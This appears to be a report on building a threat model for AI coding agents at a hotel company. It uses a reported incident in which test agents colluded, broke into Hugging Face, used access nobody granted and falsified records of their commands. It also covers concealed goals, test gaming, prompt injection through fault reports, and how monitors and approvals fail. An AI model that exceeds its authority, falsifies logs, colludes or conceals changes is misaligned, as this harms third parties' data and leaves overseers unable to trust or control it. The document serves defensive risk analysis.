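| Harm | It exposes or damages data at the company or at another organisation. |
| Strength of evidence | Seen in tests, with a real victim |
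| Assumptions | The container has flaws that nobody has found. Engineers sometimes leave passwords in code. |
| Signs to watch for | The agent tries to reach another system, uses another account or runs commands unrelated to its task. |
| Possible measures | Enforce the limits with software that the agent can't change. Remove passwords from the code. Pause the agent at its first attempt to cross a limit. |
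| Revise when | The company installs a more capable model or grants a new permission, or an agent elsewhere escapes from a similar container. |

METR looked at 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began. More than 90% of them quickly joined the attack, although their reasoning showed that they recognised it as outside their task. An instruction that only states what an agent may do is therefore a weak safeguard.

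However, OpenAI ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its products have. It later found that, in the same test, a model can try to compromise infrastructure less than one-hundredth as often when it runs with the ordinary ChatGPT product's instructions and surrounding software. The hotel company should find out which of those protections its own agent has.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. This makes the July incident look less isolated, but the count combines several kinds of behaviour, so it isn't enough by itself to raise this entry's grade.

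### Concealed pursuit of another goal

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Training has given the agent a goal that conflicts with its task, and it has a chance to act on that goal unnoticed. |
| Behaviour | It completes the task but also works towards the other goal, for example by leaving a weakness in the login page, and gives a false account of the change. |
| Harm | Somebody can break into the website months later, and the engineers can't trust their own records. |
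| Strength of evidence | Produced deliberately in experiments |
| Assumptions | The agent's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what it is doing. |
| Signs to watch for | A command has effects that don't match the record. The agent's explanation leaves out part of the change. |
| Possible measures | Keep the records where the agent can't alter them. Have engineers read the change before the agent's explanation of it. |
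| Revise when | Somebody documents this behaviour in ordinary use, or the agent behaves differently when nobody appears to be watching. |

This is the most disputed entry, and the July incident supports only half of it. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In 96 of about 1,300 records, or roughly 7%, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The fakes METR noticed were small trials, but METR could have missed better ones.

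Agents therefore do conceal things, but in the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, and they often stated this openly in their reasoning. They were trying to pass the test, as OpenAI had asked, though they went about it badly. A sceptic could fairly describe all of this as an elaborate way of gaming the tests.

The evidence for concealment from people is the covert code changes and mislabelled records in Lynch and colleagues' simulations, which were designed to put the models under pressure. The entry depends on both the concealment and the conflicting goal, so it gets the lower of their two evidence grades.

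### A good justification and a poor one

Under a duty to consider threats, the company would have to explain what it did about each entry. For the first one, instructions hidden in a file, its designer might write:

| Part | The designer's text |
|---|---|
| Options considered | A: an engineer approves every command. B: a second model screens outsiders' text for instructions. C: once the agent has opened a private file, separate software blocks it from writing to the public repository until it starts a new task with an empty memory. |
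| Choice | C, for every task |
| Reasons | A would require about 60,000 approvals a month, and engineers would soon stop reading them. B makes an attack less likely to work, but an attacker can keep trying. C works even if the agent obeys the attacker. |
| Cost | About 80 tasks a month involve both repositories. An engineer has to split each of them in two. |
| Test result that would overturn the choice | We put a secret marker in the private code and planted instructions in 500 fault reports. The marker never reached the public repository. If it ever does, we will stop the agent from reading outsiders' text until we know why. |
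| Remaining risk | An instruction can still make the agent damage the private code. The rule doesn't protect a private file that somebody has labelled as public by mistake. The head of security accepts both risks until the next revision. |

Assuming 30 commands per task, the company would have to approve 60,000 commands a month. At ten seconds each, the approvals would take 167 hours, about one engineer's full working time. Doshi and colleagues warn that people who see too many approval requests get used to them and stop paying attention, so the company would pay for that time and get little protection.

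For option B, suppose the second model catches 99% of hidden instructions. An attacker who submits 200 differently worded reports would get at least one past it with a probability of

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

if each attempt is independent. An attacker who learns from the failures would do better.

The test of option C can't rule out a small failure rate. If the true rate were 0.6%, the company would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no failure in 500 attempts. The stronger reason to trust C is that the software blocks the transfer whatever the agent tries to do. Doshi and colleagues propose rules of this kind, and they checked the idea on a formal model of an agent that manages a calendar. Their analysis quickly found ways for private data to leak without the rules, but found none with the rules in place among the sequences of steps it examined. They did not run this check on a working product,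 and the method depends on somebody labelling the data correctly.

A different designer might write this about the same threat:

> We use a leading model and screen all outside text with a second model, which blocked 99% of attacks in our tests. An engineer also reviews every change. We consider the remaining risk low because we have two independent layers of protection.

This justification fails because the agent publishes the private code when it opens the public proposal, before any engineer has looked at it. The company therefore has only one layer of protection against this harm. The justification could still pass an audit that only checks for completeness, because it includes two measures, a number and a conclusion.

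The 99% is also hard to interpret without knowing who wrote the attacks. If the company's own staff copied them from a public list, an attacker with a new idea might get past the filter much more often. Finally, no result would prove the designer wrong. He could still write "low" if the filter blocked only 90% of attacks next year.

Even when the review comes in time to prevent a harm, it wouldn't be fully independent. Carlucci and colleagues note that a reviewer usually reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, and tends to check whether the code fits the explanation. Even a careful engineer could miss a change that the explanation doesn't mention.

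### STPA: starting from unsafe actions

The four entries came from asking what an agent might do wrong. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, is instead used to find how the people and systems in control could lose control. Thomas (2020) lists flawed assumptions, missing requirements, human confusion and interactions between systems among the causes it can reveal, none of which requires an attacker or even a broken part.

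In Doshi and colleagues' calendar agent example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's coworkers about the change, including the reason for it. The harm comes from combining two functions, reading the calendar and sending emails, that are harmless on their own.

An analyst using STPA follows four steps:

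1. Decide which losses are unacceptable, and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, including the actions each controller can take and the feedback it receives.
3. For each action, ask when it would be unsafe. It could be missing, be harmful in itself, come at the wrong time, or last too long or not long enough.
4. Work out how each of those situations could come about.

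Take the entry on acting beyond granted authority. The loss is damage to another organisation's data. The security team controls the agent, and one of its actions is to stop it. The third step then gives:

| How stopping the agent could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody stops it | The agent logs in to another system with a password it found, and the monitoring software doesn't cover that kind of task. |
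| Stopping it causes harm | Shutting down the container deletes the records, so nobody can find out which systems the agent reached. |
| The team stops it too late | The agent has already copied the data. |
| The stop doesn't last long enough | An engineer restarts the agent before anybody has changed the password. |

The second and fourth rows would be easy to miss in a list of bad things that agents do, because the mistake isn't the agent's. They also suggest simple measures, such as storing the records outside the container and changing exposed passwords before any restart.

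The third row depends mainly on arithmetic. Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a coding agent inside a typical AI company, using public documents. Where those documents give a figure, a human sees a suspicious case about 30 minutes after the agent has finished. If an agent crosses a limit ten minutes into a four-hour task, it runs for another 230 minutes. At one command every five seconds, it runs 2,760 more commands, and a human sees the case about 30 minutes after the last one.

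The fourth step is to explain why the delay occurs. Carlucci and colleagues give two possible reasons: the warning waits in a queue, or it arrives promptly but the company's decision procedure takes too long. They propose that the company must be able to intervene faster than the agent can do harm, or else must slow the agent down or hold back its output. The hotel company could meet this requirement by holding any attempt by the agent to reach another system until a person approves it. These attempts should be few enough that engineers still read them.

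Thirty minutes is too slow to stop a leak of the private code, which takes only one command. But it isn't always too slow. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

STPA can also cover the disputed fourth entry. If an agent falsifies its records, the security team receives wrong feedback, and analysts can trace what happens next without settling why the agent did it.

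The method depends heavily on judgement. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that two analysts could draw different diagrams and find different problems. They used a language model to suggest scenarios, and they treat the results as candidates, not a complete list. They also decline to rank the problems, because nobody outside the AI companies has the data to estimate how often each would occur.

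### Why the entries have no probabilities

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why nobody can yet give a good estimate of which of the four threats is most likely.

They describe three sources of data, all with serious problems. Tests show that a model can do something, but not how often it will do so in practice. Incident reports are incomplete and often leave out what the AI contributed. Experts are scarce and need data from the other two sources to calibrate their guesses. Some researchers ask language models to play the experts, which is cheaper, but then the systems under assessment help to estimate their own risk.

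OpenAI's factor of 100 shows how much this matters. Suppose the hotel company read that agents exceeded their authority in 1% of test runs. With 2,000 tasks a month, it would expect 20 such cases monthly. If its own setup reduced the rate by a factor of 100, it would expect one every five months. The higher rate would be a reason to switch the agent off, but the lower one might be acceptable with good monitoring.

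Separate safeguards don't fail independently, since an agent that gets round one can probably get round the next. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models still assume independence because modelling the dependencies quickly becomes unmanageable. Going from five quantities to ten raises the number of pairs that could be related from 10 to 45.

Unknown failures are harder still, because a company that adds up the risks on its list leaves out everything it didn't think of, and so gets only a lower bound on the total risk. That is enough to decide which measure to introduce first, but showing that the agent is safe requires an upper bound, and there is no agreed test for when a set of scenarios is complete.

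No one can check the estimates for catastrophes against what happened either, as insurers can with floods. Jackson and colleagues instead suggest partial checks, such as running a controlled trial of one step in a scenario or changing an uncertain input to see whether the conclusion changes.

They still favour numbers, because without them it is hard to compare risks or decide whether a measure is worth its cost. Carlucci and colleagues reply, in effect, that estimates made from public information would look more precise than they are. The hotel company can follow both views. It could estimate how often its agent games the tests by comparing results on visible and hidden tests every month. For concealed pursuit of another goal, any number would be a guess, and the manager would learn more from the description "produced deliberately in experiments".

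The workshop's most practical advice is to record each assumption with its evidence and to update the threat model when something important changes, as well as on fixed dates. The last field of each entry serves this purpose. A new AI model is a particularly good reason to revise the threat model, because it can make every safeguard the company tuned to the old one out of date at once.

### What the published lists had missed

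The July attack can also serve as a check on the threat lists available at the time. ISO/IEC 27090 is excluded because it came out in October. NIST's catalogue, ETSI's standard and guide, and the EU code of practice had all appeared by the end of 2025.

| Part of the attack | Closest earlier description | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| An agent obeyed another agent's "GO" | NIST: instructions hidden in text that a model reads | NIST assumes that an attacker planted them |
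| Agents cheated to pass a test | EU code: misalignment with human intent | The code names the tendency, but not the impossible tasks that encouraged it |
| Agents with separate tasks worked together | EU code: collusion with other AI systems | It is one entry in a long list of possible sources of risk |
| Agents used access that nobody had given them | ETSI: grant only the permissions a system needs, and list everything it can access | ETSI's guide asks about harm to the organisation itself, and Hugging Face was an outsider |
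| Agents falsified records | EU code: evading human oversight | The agents were trying to fool a scorer, not a human |

The security lists were weakest on causes. NIST leaves out failures without an attacker, so the main reason for the attack was outside its scope. ETSI's advice on permissions was more useful because it applies whatever the cause. The EU code came closest to naming the behaviour, but an engineer couldn't have learned what to look for from a short entry such as "collusion".

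Better descriptions might not have prevented the attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour emerged more than two months earlier. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages and agents using the internet without permission. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage, but the responders didn't know how significant the messages were. They fixed what they knew about, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

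OpenAI had also recognised the threat and built software to monitor agents' written reasoning. The software covered most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not these tests, where it was needed. The hotel company therefore has reason to apply its threat model to experiments as well as daily work, and to write down who will watch for each warning sign.

Three of the four entries above rely on the attack for evidence, so it isn't a fair test of the set. A fairer test would be to leave all four unchanged until the next serious incident and then count what they missed.
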